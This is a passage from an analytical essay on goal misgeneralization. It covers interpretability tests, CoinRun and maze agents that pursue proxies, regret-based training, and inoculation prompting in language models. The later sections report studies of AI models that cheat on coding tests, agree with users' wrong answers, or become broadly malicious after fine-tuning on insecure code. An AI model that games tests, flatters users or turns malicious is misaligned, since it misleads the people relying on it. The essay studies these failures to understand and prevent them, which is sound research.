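With the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match, so all four units are 0 and the network answers "yes". With the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair doesn't match, and h₁ is 1. If we run the first input again but copy in h₁ and h₂ from the second, the sums are 1 and 0, so the network answers "no". The algorithm predicts this, because a pair that matches is not like a pair that doesn't. The network passes every other such test too, so we can reasonably say that h₁ and h₂ together represent whether the first pair matches.

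A different network can solve the same task and fail the test. Suppose it has two hidden units, d₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and d₂, which is 1 if the final answer is "yes". The output copies d₂. A probe on d₁ could decode with perfect accuracy whether the first pair matches, even though the output doesn't use d₁. Copying d₁ from the second input into the first leaves d₂ at 1, so the network still outputs "yes".

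In trained networks, the relevant information is usually spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained on this task could not match the algorithm's steps to sets of individual units, but could match each step to a direction made up of many units after rotating the activation space. Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically by adjusting the rotation until the interventions have the predicted effects.

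### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers who translate the activations before testing them have to decide which translations to allow. If they allow flexible enough translations, the two-unit network that just failed the test will pass it.

We can describe the network's state by d₁ and a new variable e, which is 1 if d₁ = d₂ and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, because d₂ can be recovered from d₁ and e. On every normal input, e is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both d₁ and e are 1. If we copy d₁ = 0 from the second input and keep e at 1, d₂ must equal d₁, so d₂ is also 0. The network then answers "no", as the algorithm predicts. The same method gives the predicted answer for every other pair of inputs.

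The network hasn't changed. The intervention now succeeds because translating back to the original units changes d₂, which contains the final answer. In effect, the translation does the comparison that the network was supposed to do.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the translation is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that every layer preserves all information about the input, that each possible output can be produced by some state of every layer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the first assumption lets a translation compute any variable the algorithm needs from a layer, and the second lets it write back a state that gives the predicted answer.

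They also show that such translations can be learned in practice. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. On the task with two pairs, a flexible non-linear translation reached over 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

In another experiment, language models had to complete sentences in which two people find something and one of them gives it to the other. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm even with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. An untrained network can't be carrying out this algorithm in any interesting sense, so the algorithm must have come from the translation.

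*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network causally, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Sutter and colleagues also cite Makelov and colleagues, who warn of "interpretability illusions" when researchers edit a chosen subspace of a network's activations, and a published reply that disputes their arguments.

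### Do restrictions restore the content?

The simplest response is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. No linear translation lets the two-unit network pass. If two inputs have the same d₂, copying the encoding of the first pair from one to the other under a linear translation adds an amount to d₂ that depends only on the change in d₁. For the same change in d₁, the copy would have to turn "yes" into "no" in one case and "no" into "yes" in another, and adding the same amount can't do both.

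The language models gave similar results. In the largest, with 410 million parameters, linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress at the task. An eight-layer non-linear translation was nearly perfect from the start of training.

Researchers have to justify restricting the search to linear encodings. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear results are more meaningful, but say they can't give a formal argument for this. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, and a linear search in such a network could miss a variable that the network uses. Linearity is therefore a hypothesis about how a particular network encodes information, and it needs evidence in each case.

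In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that a network implements every algorithm that some translation aligns with it, since an experimenter can use the translation to control the network. But they deny that every such alignment explains anything. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested situations, and there is little reason to expect a contrived translation to do so.

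Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A translation they fitted on one set of names had low accuracy on another. If it had found how the model tracks the order of names, it should have worked for any names, so the failure suggests that it had only memorised how to produce the right answers. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear translations helped to predict a language model's behaviour on new versions of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

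I think this reply is largely successful against triviality.

It doesn't restore uniqueness, since several encodings can all make correct predictions, as the cheese channels do. That matters less if the claim is only that the network uses a certain encoding, not that it uses no others.

Goal misgeneralization poses a harder problem, because new tests drawn from the training levels can't separate two features that always appear together. Consider two simple algorithms for the CoinRun critic, one that gives a high value if the coin is in view and one that gives a high value if the end wall is in view. Suppose a researcher finds a linear direction in the activations that carries this information to the output, and tests it with interchange interventions between thousands of new training levels. The coin and the wall appear together in every level, so copying "the coin is in view" from one picture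 to another has the same predicted effect as copying "the wall is in view". Both algorithms pass every test, so the researcher can't tell from the results which label for the direction is correct.

Restricting the translation or holding out more training levels does not help with this, because the problem is again a lack of overlap, now inside the network. To decide between the labels, the researcher needs pictures in which the coin is away from the wall. Mini and colleagues had the equivalent for the maze, since they took activations from mazes with the cheese far from the corner.

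The choice of those pictures then affects the answer, as it did when researchers edited only the input. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about a child who solves the task with shapes and faces but fails with arrows. They would conclude that the child's internal state represents sameness only within a limited domain. Similarly, a direction in the critic's activations could follow the wall in one set of altered levels and something else in another.

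## Training levels that separate the goal from the proxy

If a common cause makes a proxy correlate with the intended goal, training on levels that break the correlation should keep an agent from learning the proxy. In CoinRun, this means changing the rule that puts the coin beside the wall. Researchers have tried such changes in several games, and the changes generally help. But the causal graph leaves out facts that determine how many changed levels an agent needs and which changes work.

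### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the percentage of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They tested the agents on levels where the coin was always placed randomly and counted how often an agent missed it and ran to the end. This happened far less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins than when none did, and raising the percentage reduced it further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, which is somewhat stronger than the original claim.

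Shah and colleagues instead widened the part of the level where the coin could appear during training. They averaged results over 10 random seeds and tested on 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible, so it seems to have touched coins only by accident. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level did well with coins anywhere.

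Langosco and colleagues broke the correlation between the coin and the end of the level in few training levels, but in those the coin could be anywhere. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in steps of 10%, so "the rightmost 20%" presumably means that the coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. If so, it was away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels, but never in the first three quarters of any level.

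The same kind of change worked less well in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. In a 5-by-5 region the cheese is seldom in the corner, so an agent that walks to the corner and stays there fails in most training mazes. Mini and colleagues examined a network trained with a region of this size, and it still often chose the corner over the cheese.

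The layout of the games may explain the difference. The rule "go right until a coin is near, then get it" fits all of Shah and colleagues' training levels and also works in the test, because the agent starts at the left and passes nearly every coin on its way. The rule "go towards the top right until cheese is near, then get it" fits the training mazes equally well, but it fails when the cheese is in a part of the maze that the agent never passes. Varying the cheese's position within a region ruled out the corner as a goal but left the region as a new proxy.

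If this is true, the agent that generalised well in CoinRun may still have been heading right. A coin behind its starting point would be a better test, although no training level prepared the agent for that either.

### When is the difference worth learning?

Training levels that separate the goal from the proxy can make the goal identifiable, because the data then fit only one of the candidates. They can also favor the right candidate during training, because a policy that pursues the wrong one earns less reward.

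In CoinRun, two episodes with the coin halfway along the level would be enough for a careful observer to identify the reward rule, even after many thousands of ordinary levels. Four rules fit the original training levels, and these episodes would eliminate three of them. In one, the agent touches the coin and receives a reward of 10. In the other, it reaches the end without touching the coin and receives nothing.

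The pressure depends on how common such episodes are. Suppose a fraction e of the training levels separate the coin from the end, and an agent running to the end still hits the coin in a share q of those. It loses 10 points in the rest, so compared with an agent that always gets the coin, its expected loss per level is

10e(1 − q).

For q = 0.5, this gives:

| Share of separating levels (e) | Expected loss per level | Average reward |
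|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005 | 9.9995 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The value of q is realistic. *CoinRun* reports tests in which a program that only moved and jumped to the right reached 55.5% of randomly placed coins.

At 2%, ignoring the coin loses the agent as much reward as dying in one extra level out of every hundred. While the agent still dies often, it can gain more by learning to jump. Later, missed coins may be the largest remaining loss. Each missed coin gives a sizable training signal, but between two such episodes the network trains on many others in which ignoring the coin loses no reward.

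The pressure in the maze is weak for a different reason. An agent that walks to the corner and then back to the cheese still gets the full reward, only later. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a ten-step detour reduces the reward by about 1%, or 0.1 points. That equals the loss in CoinRun when 2% of levels separate the goal from the proxy, although nearly every maze now separates the cheese from the corner. So counting the separating levels isn't enough. The two games had different results, so the size of the loss is probably not the whole explanation either.

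The confounding model doesn't include this pressure. A statistician who adjusts for the weather can handle a rare combination of weather and clothes by collecting enough data to make the estimate precise. But training on average reward weights each kind of level by its frequency, and more data with the same mix of levels doesn't change those weights. The agents that hoarded shields had evidence from training that shields never earned a reward, but little incentive to act on it.

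### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this observation into two theorems. They write V(π; θ) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π in a level θ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true reward in that level. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing in the sense defined earlier. As before, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment.

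Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise expected value, the average reward over a fixed distribution of training levels. Training never quite reaches the maximum, so the proof covers every policy whose average is within some small ε of it. If α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true reward.

A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average training loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, where a share β of the levels are distinguishing, such a policy can lose more than C in each of them.

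This theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. The policy that training finds among the acceptable ones depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out of their model.

Their remedy uses regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward in a level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

The minimax expected regret objective is to find the policy whose expected regret is lowest when an adversary chooses the worst distribution of levels for it:

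min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ),

where Λ is a distribution over levels. They prove that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best true reward in deployment, whatever mixture of the available levels deployment brings.

The policy observes which level it is in, so one policy could act optimally in all of them. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in every mixture of levels. When the agent can't see the whole level, a weaker bound holds, because even the best policy may have some regret.

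In the worked example, an agent that ignores the coin loses 0.1 points per level on average. An adversary could give it only levels in which it misses the coin, where it loses 10 points each time, a hundred times the average. The adversary can find these levels by selecting for high regret, so it needs neither a causal graph nor a description of the proxy.

An adversary that selects levels for low reward instead of high regret could choose only levels where a wall seals off the coin. Every policy scores zero on those levels, so the agent would learn nothing from them. Regret there is also zero, because no policy could have done better.

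### Rare levels and bad estimates

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid games. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it usually shares a square with a dish. The third is their version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained with no such levels and with only such levels. They drew every test level from the generator of distinguishing levels.

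In both the corner game and Keys and Chests, training on average reward failed until about 10% of levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Training for substantially longer in that game lowered the required share only slightly, which suggests that the agents weren't simply short of data.

The dish game also fits the confounding model best, because the generator moves the cheese and dish together from maze to maze. Perhaps it needed fewer separating levels because its agents had to search for an object anyway, while agents in the corner game could learn a fixed destination. This is a guess, since there are only three games to compare.

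The adversaries in these experiments are practical approximations. Robust prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same and also makes random edits to the stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible reward in a level. The researchers used either the exact value, computed by a program that solves the maze, or the highest reward the agent had earned there.

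In the corner game, every version prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact values prevented it in all three games at every nonzero percentage tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. The other versions failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, since the adversary can't store a level that never comes up. The edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. But to design such an edit, such as one that moves the cheese away from the corner, the designer must already have anticipated the problem.

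Bad regret estimates caused the other failure. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the agent's best past reward as its estimate of the best possible reward. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom does well there by chance. If it has never done well in a level, its best past reward is low, and so is the estimated regret, even when a better policy could earn more. The adversary then drops the levels it should keep.

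The theorems also require a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. CoinRun provides one, because the game still rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it lies. In the maze with the yellow line, the regret of an agent that picks the gem is undefined until somebody decides how much reward the gem and the red line should give, so an adversary has no regret to maximise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases like this.

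### Asking a person which goal is right

ACE, an agent that plays *CoinRun*, learns from test levels without receiving any reward in them. It first trains on the usual levels, where the coin is always at the end. It then plays 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and stores images from the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In the experiment, one corresponded to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin.

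A person can then look at a typical high-scoring image for each of the two candidate functions and choose one. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on test levels, using the chosen function in place of a reward. A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximises the average of the two functions.

| Agent | Coins reached in 50,000 test levels |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
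| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70% |

The paper calls the last result a more than fourfold improvement over standard training because it counts only the coins beyond those reached by random moves to the right. If all coins are counted, the increase is about a fifth. The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim to have solved the problem. Its behaviour did improve, though. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and got the coin.

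The company's algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at those two candidates. The paper relates it to methods that train several predictors to agree on the labelled data and differ elsewhere. These methods make good use of unlabelled levels, since images with the coin away from the end show that the two goals can require different behaviour. Without a reward, though, the images don't show which goal is intended. The person resolves this by choosing a goal, while the prudent agent hedges between them.

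This approach also suits the maze with the yellow line, where the designers have to decide what they want anyway. An algorithm could show them a gem and a red line and ask which one the agent should reach. The approach works only if the intended goal is among the candidates, and only for differences that show up in the unlabelled levels.

### Hidden causes in goal-directed robots

The experiments so far change the training levels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *DSAP*, try to remove confounding from the learned policy instead. (They are not the Wang and Zhao who penalised reward models for preferring long answers.) Their agents receive a description of the goal as an input. The researchers hypothesise that these agents fail on new goals partly because a hidden common cause affects both the scene and the goal. In their example, a robot learns to lift a cube and then has to lift a sphere. The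 object's shape changes what the scene looks like and also what the goal looks like. In their graph, this opens a backdoor path:

scene ← shape → goal → action.

If the shape were observed, one could adjust for it with the formula from the shorts example. Since it isn't, they use a stand-in, a learned graph of which parts of the scene affect which other parts from one step to the next. Let s be the full description of the scene, z a shorter one that the network computes, and 𝒢 the learned graph. The adjustment for the shorter description is then

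P(z | do(s)) = Σ_𝒢 P(z | s, 𝒢) P(𝒢),

and a similar formula gives the action from z. In practice, the program averages over a few sampled graphs. The graph also lets the network discard objects that have nothing to do with the robot's actions, such as a block that it can't move.

In three simulated tasks with changed conditions, this method had the highest average success rate over 10 random seeds.

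| Task | DSAP | Best other method | DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | DSAP without the shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a sphere instead of a cube | 94.6% | 90.1% | 77.4% | 69.6% |
| Wipe a table with more friction | 96.9% | 81.6% | 75.6% | 71.8% |
| Stack blocks of new shapes and colours | 89.9% | 86.9% | 81.3% | 58.3% |

The method's lead is clear only in the wiping task. In the other two tasks, it is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. The right graph helps, but in the stacking task the method stayed far ahead of the version without the shorter description even when the graph was wrong. Much of the benefit there may therefore come from the shorter description itself.

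The causal explanation is less convincing than the results. It concerns the effect of the scene on the agent's own action, which depends only on the network's inputs. Researchers can change those inputs one at a time, so it is hard to see how a hidden cause could bias an estimate of that effect. Adjustment also averages over the shapes that occurred in training. If those were all cubes, the average can't include a sphere, which is the same lack of overlap as in CoinRun.

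A robot that fails to lift a sphere has usually lost a capability rather than adopted another goal, so these experiments provide no direct evidence about goal misgeneralization. The method also might not remove the CoinRun proxy. Its graph describes how the scene changes, and the wall affects the scene by stopping the agent, so the wall would probably stay in the graph. The method also needs a scene already divided into separate components, which its developers name as its key limitation, and the CoinRun agent gets only pixels.

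### What a robust agent must know

All of these methods aim for an agent that does well when the environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. This seems to strongly support a causal account of misgeneralization, since a correct causal model would not show walls as a cause of rewards.

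The theorem concerns a decision-maker with a known utility function, which scores each outcome. Suppose we know its policy for every "local" intervention, which sets or transforms a variable without regard to the others, and for every random mixture of such interventions. If its regret is always zero, we can use these policies to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect utility. If its regret is at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate. It may miss very weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

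The ice cream seller illustrates how the reconstruction works. Each morning he decides whether to bring an ice cream for the man in shorts. His utility is 1 if he brings one and the man buys it, or if he brings none and the man doesn't want one. Otherwise it is 0. So he should bring one whenever the chance of a purchase is above 50%. On cloudy days the chance is 10%, so he brings none.

Suppose that somebody makes every day cloudy and, on a known share p of days, also makes the man buy an ice cream. The chance of a purchase is then 0.1(1 − p) + p, which reaches 50% at p = 0.44. A seller without regret changes his decision at that point, so an observer who sees the change and knows the seller's utility can calculate the 10% chance of a purchase on a cloudy day without the intervention. If every day is sunny instead, the chance is already 60% and the seller brings an ice cream. To change his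 decision, somebody has to prevent purchases on a share p of days. The chance is then 0.6(1 − p), which falls to 50% when p is one sixth, and the observer can calculate the 60% from that. The observer has now worked out the effect of sunshine on ice cream purchases from the seller's decisions. If somebody handed out shorts, the seller would still change his decision at the same values of p. A seller who thought that shorts caused purchases would change his decision at the wrong point and lose sales.

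Saying that the agent "learned a causal model" therefore means that its policy, taken over all those interventions, contains the same information as the model. Its network does not have to contain anything that looks like a graph.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must have low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt assume the agent is told which intervention has occurred, but this makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least as much knowledge. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The theorem has exceptions, but only for finely tuned probabilities. Finally, the agent's decision must not affect utility by changing the environment. The seller's decision meets this condition because it doesn't change the man's appetite. CoinRun and the mazes don't,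 because the agent's moves affect the states that follow. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but they don't prove it.

The most important assumption for goal misgeneralization is that the agent's utility is known. An observer who is wrong about the utility may misread the agent's beliefs. Suppose the seller minds unsold ice creams a little more than missed sales, and brings one only if the chance of a purchase is above 55%. On cloudy days he now changes his decision at p = 0.5. An observer who assumed the original utility would conclude that the man never buys ice cream on cloudy days. The observer could find the error by controlling the purchase completely, making the man buy on a known share of days and stopping him from buying on the rest. The seller would then change his decision when that share reached 55%, whatever the weather.

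The theorem also doesn't determine which utility an agent will acquire. Richens and Everitt's examples of local interventions include changing the position of objects in a game, which covers moving the coin. An agent that runs to the end of every level has high regret about coins when the coin moves, so the theorem has no implications for what it knows about them. The same agent has low regret under the proxy goal of reaching the end. If the theorem does extend to games, the agent must have learned what affects reaching the end, which includes pits, enemies and walls but not the coin's position.

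A complete causal model would not determine the agent's goal either. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility defined on the environment's variables. An agent could use the same model of CoinRun to get the coin or to run past it.

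## Two traits taught together to a language model

Moving the coin or the cheese breaks the link between the proxy and the intended goal. Researchers have found ways to change what a language model learns during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) without breaking such a link. In their simplest experiments, every training example shows the same two traits, so the examples don't indicate which one the researchers want.

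### Answers in Spanish and in capitals

Two papers published in October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, test the same method (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait. When they remove the instruction at test time, the model shows much less of that trait.

Tan and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct answers to school maths problems entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem as a system prompt. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these examples, then removed the instruction and gave the model 100 unrelated chat requests. Another model judged whether each answer was in Spanish and whether it was in capitals.

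Without the added instruction, GPT-4.1 learned both to answer in Spanish and to write in capitals. When trained with an instruction that asked for Spanish, it answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and reported exactly how often its answers showed only one of the traits. They tested the model with a neutral system prompt and with the same prompt plus a request to be concise.

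| Instruction in training | English capitals, neutral prompt | Ordinary Spanish, neutral prompt | English capitals, concise | Ordinary Spanish, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral prompt) | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The remaining answers had both traits or neither. The model trained with the instruction to use capitals wrote ordinary Spanish almost every time, although its training data contained none. The instruction to speak Spanish worked less well, and its effect depended heavily on the test prompt.

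### The same traits in every run

The graph of the answers is simple. This is a reconstruction:

- rewriting step → Spanish
- rewriting step → capitals

The rewriting step causes both traits, so it is the common cause that the confounding model requires. But the graph is symmetric, like the one for the yellow line, so it gives no reason to call either trait the proxy. Every answer in the fine-tuning data has both traits, so they correlate only if one adds ordinary answers, which have neither. Even then, no answer is in English with all capitals or in Spanish with normal capitalization, the combinations that would separate the traits.

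This is true of all three rows in the table, yet the three models generalised differently. The joint distribution of the two traits therefore doesn't determine which one a model will carry into new situations. The maze agents whose preferences changed with the random seed also suggested this, but here the researchers caused the difference deliberately.

Adding the instruction changes the training data, since the instruction is part of it. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues kept the fine-tuning data the same, including the system prompt, and varied only what Qwen had learned beforehand. They first taught it to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." Then they fine-tuned it on German answers, each preceded by "You are Alice." The model still answered in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob." When they skipped the first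 stage, the same fine-tuning led the model to answer in German under both prompts.

The model kept speaking Spanish as Bob because it already associated Alice with German. The first stage had also taught it to speak Spanish as Bob, but that wasn't enough on its own. After the same first stage, training on German answers with a neutral prompt made it speak German as Bob. Such associations don't always work as well. In a version with capitals and Spanish, "You are Bob." was about as effective as asking for Spanish directly, but "You are Alice." was less effective than asking for capitals.

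The traits don't need a common cause either. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They kept only reviews that fitted a pattern: those that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. In a reconstructed graph, both variables affect whether a review enters the training set:

mentions ambiance → review kept ← rating

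Statisticians call this selection bias. Two variables can correlate among the kept reviews even if they are unrelated among all reviews. Wichers and colleagues then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. With the best wording, telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the pattern. Instructions that mentioned food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse.

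### Editing the network during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves even the prompts alone. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works. Researchers choose directions in the network's activations that represent an unwanted concept and remove them throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the activations h become

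h − (h · v)v.

The product h · v measures how far the activations point along v, so the edit leaves no component in that direction. The edit applies both when the network computes its output and when training computes the weight updates. Training therefore can't reduce the error by making the network use this direction more, and has to change something else.

Riché and colleagues propose a different edit using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model. They first train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then keep it attached and frozen while they train a second adapter on examples with both traits, and remove the first adapter afterward. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, the second can fit the examples while learning less of it.

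In one test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second letter eight places, and so on. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. The training answers contained no ordinary French words, but with the extra adapter the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed here because the original model couldn't use the cipher when asked to.

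An adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect, so merely disturbing the network isn't enough. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in several cases, but less than one trained on the relevant trait.

Averaged over nine pairs of traits, concept ablation did worse than both the adapters and inoculation prompting on the trade-off between suppressing one trait and keeping the other. The results varied a lot between pairs, and the confidence intervals are wide. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes another edit, a penalty that applies only when fine-tuning strengthens selected internal features in a direction associated with misalignment.

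It matters more here that some of these methods work at all than how they rank. The researchers can train on exactly the same text with and without an edit, so even a complete description of that text would not be enough to predict what the model will generalise.

### Explaining one trait away

Someone who favours the causal explanation can answer that the graph was too small. The instruction is a variable too, and so is any general habit the assistant may have:

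instruction → Spanish answer ← general habit

When two causes share an effect, learning that one of them is present makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. An answer in Spanish is evidence that the speaker habitually uses Spanish, but much weaker evidence if somebody had just asked for Spanish.

To put invented numbers on it, let a learner start with a 1% probability that the assistant has a habit of always answering in Spanish. An assistant without the habit answers in Spanish 0.1% of the time after a neutral prompt and 95% of the time after the instruction. One Spanish answer after a neutral prompt raises the probability of the habit to

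0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 91%.

After the instruction, 0.95 replaces 0.001 and the probability stays at about 1%.

Tan and colleagues apply the same idea to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also becomes misaligned in unrelated conversations. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the broader misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues hypothesise that the prompt explains away the malice that the model would otherwise infer from the code.

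I think this is a plausible account of the experiments, but it abandons much of the confounding model. The researchers produced the Spanish answers first and added the instruction afterwards, so the instruction had no effect on the language when the data was generated. The arrow from instruction to Spanish represents only an expectation learned in earlier training, so the larger graph describes the model's prior knowledge rather than its training environment.

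The fine-tuning data can't confirm that graph either. The instruction comes before every answer, and every answer is in Spanish and in capitals. Because none of the three varies, the data lack overlap and are equally consistent with the instruction causing Spanish, capitals, both or neither.

Models sometimes seem to tie both traits to the instruction. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization, meaning that the model learns a trait but shows it mainly when some feature of the training prompts is present. When they repeated the experiment with Spanish and capitals, the fixed instruction suppressed both traits, including the one it didn't name. Using many rephrasings of the instruction brought back the wanted trait, but also more of the unwanted one.

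In several other experiments, irrelevant sentences such as "Honey never spoils" also suppressed traits, occasionally as effectively as a real inoculation prompt. With Spanish and capitals, they instead made both traits generalise better. Riché and Warncke used a single random seed for each result. They still believe that inoculation, when it works well, mainly acts on the trait named in the prompt.

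A suppressed trait can also come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, after inoculated training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. Riché and colleagues found that prompts which negate the training instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", can have this effect too. If the model had only learned to be malicious on request, a request not to be malicious shouldn't make it malicious. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to prevent this by replacing the instruction with a learned token that users can't type, and removing the token before deployment.

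### Predicting the effect of an instruction

If explaining away is the right account, an instruction that elicits a trait more strongly before fine-tuning should suppress it better afterwards. Wichers and colleagues tested this prediction in their four settings and found correlations between the two of 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for a model that agreed with users' wrong answers and for one that cheated on coding tests.

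A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. Some of that correlation may come from separating relevant instructions from the neutral and unrelated ones included in the calculation, which is easier than ranking the relevant ones. For a second model that cheated on coding tests, Qwen 2 7B base, the method made no useful prediction because none of the instructions elicited any cheating beforehand, yet some of them still worked well as inoculations.

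Small changes in wording can matter more than the graph would lead us to expect. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

Tan and colleagues found a stranger result in a model trained on lists of numbers. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write the lists, then fine-tuned another copy on them. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but one to love birds didn't. The instruction to hate owls can't have worked by explaining away a love of owls. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" itself. This fits the result, but it is an explanation after the fact.

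The explanation of why the method works has also changed since the first experiments. In the discussion under the blog post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project recalls the original theory that the instruction makes the rewarded behaviour count as obedience. They now think the method works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

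Training details that the graph leaves out also matter. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), inoculation suppresses the accompanying traits more strongly when the model is trained to predict the prompt as well as the answer.

The broader prediction, that relevant instructions work better than irrelevant ones, has held up better. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and a strong instruction reduced emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Instructions that elicited the trait worked better than placebo instructions. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that inoculation prompting rarely gets models to correct a user's false claim, which requires more than just not agreeing with it.

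So researchers can use the larger graph to make some predictions, but only after measuring how the particular model responds to the instruction. Even then, they can't predict which of two similar wordings will work or how much of the other trait will remain.

### Is answering in Spanish a goal?

A model that always answers in Spanish has a proxy goal under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, since answering in Spanish is a task. The case is weak under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the plain rule "write the answer in Spanish" predicts the behaviour as well as any desire to do so. In the tests, the model never faces an obstacle to answering in Spanish or has several ways to do it.

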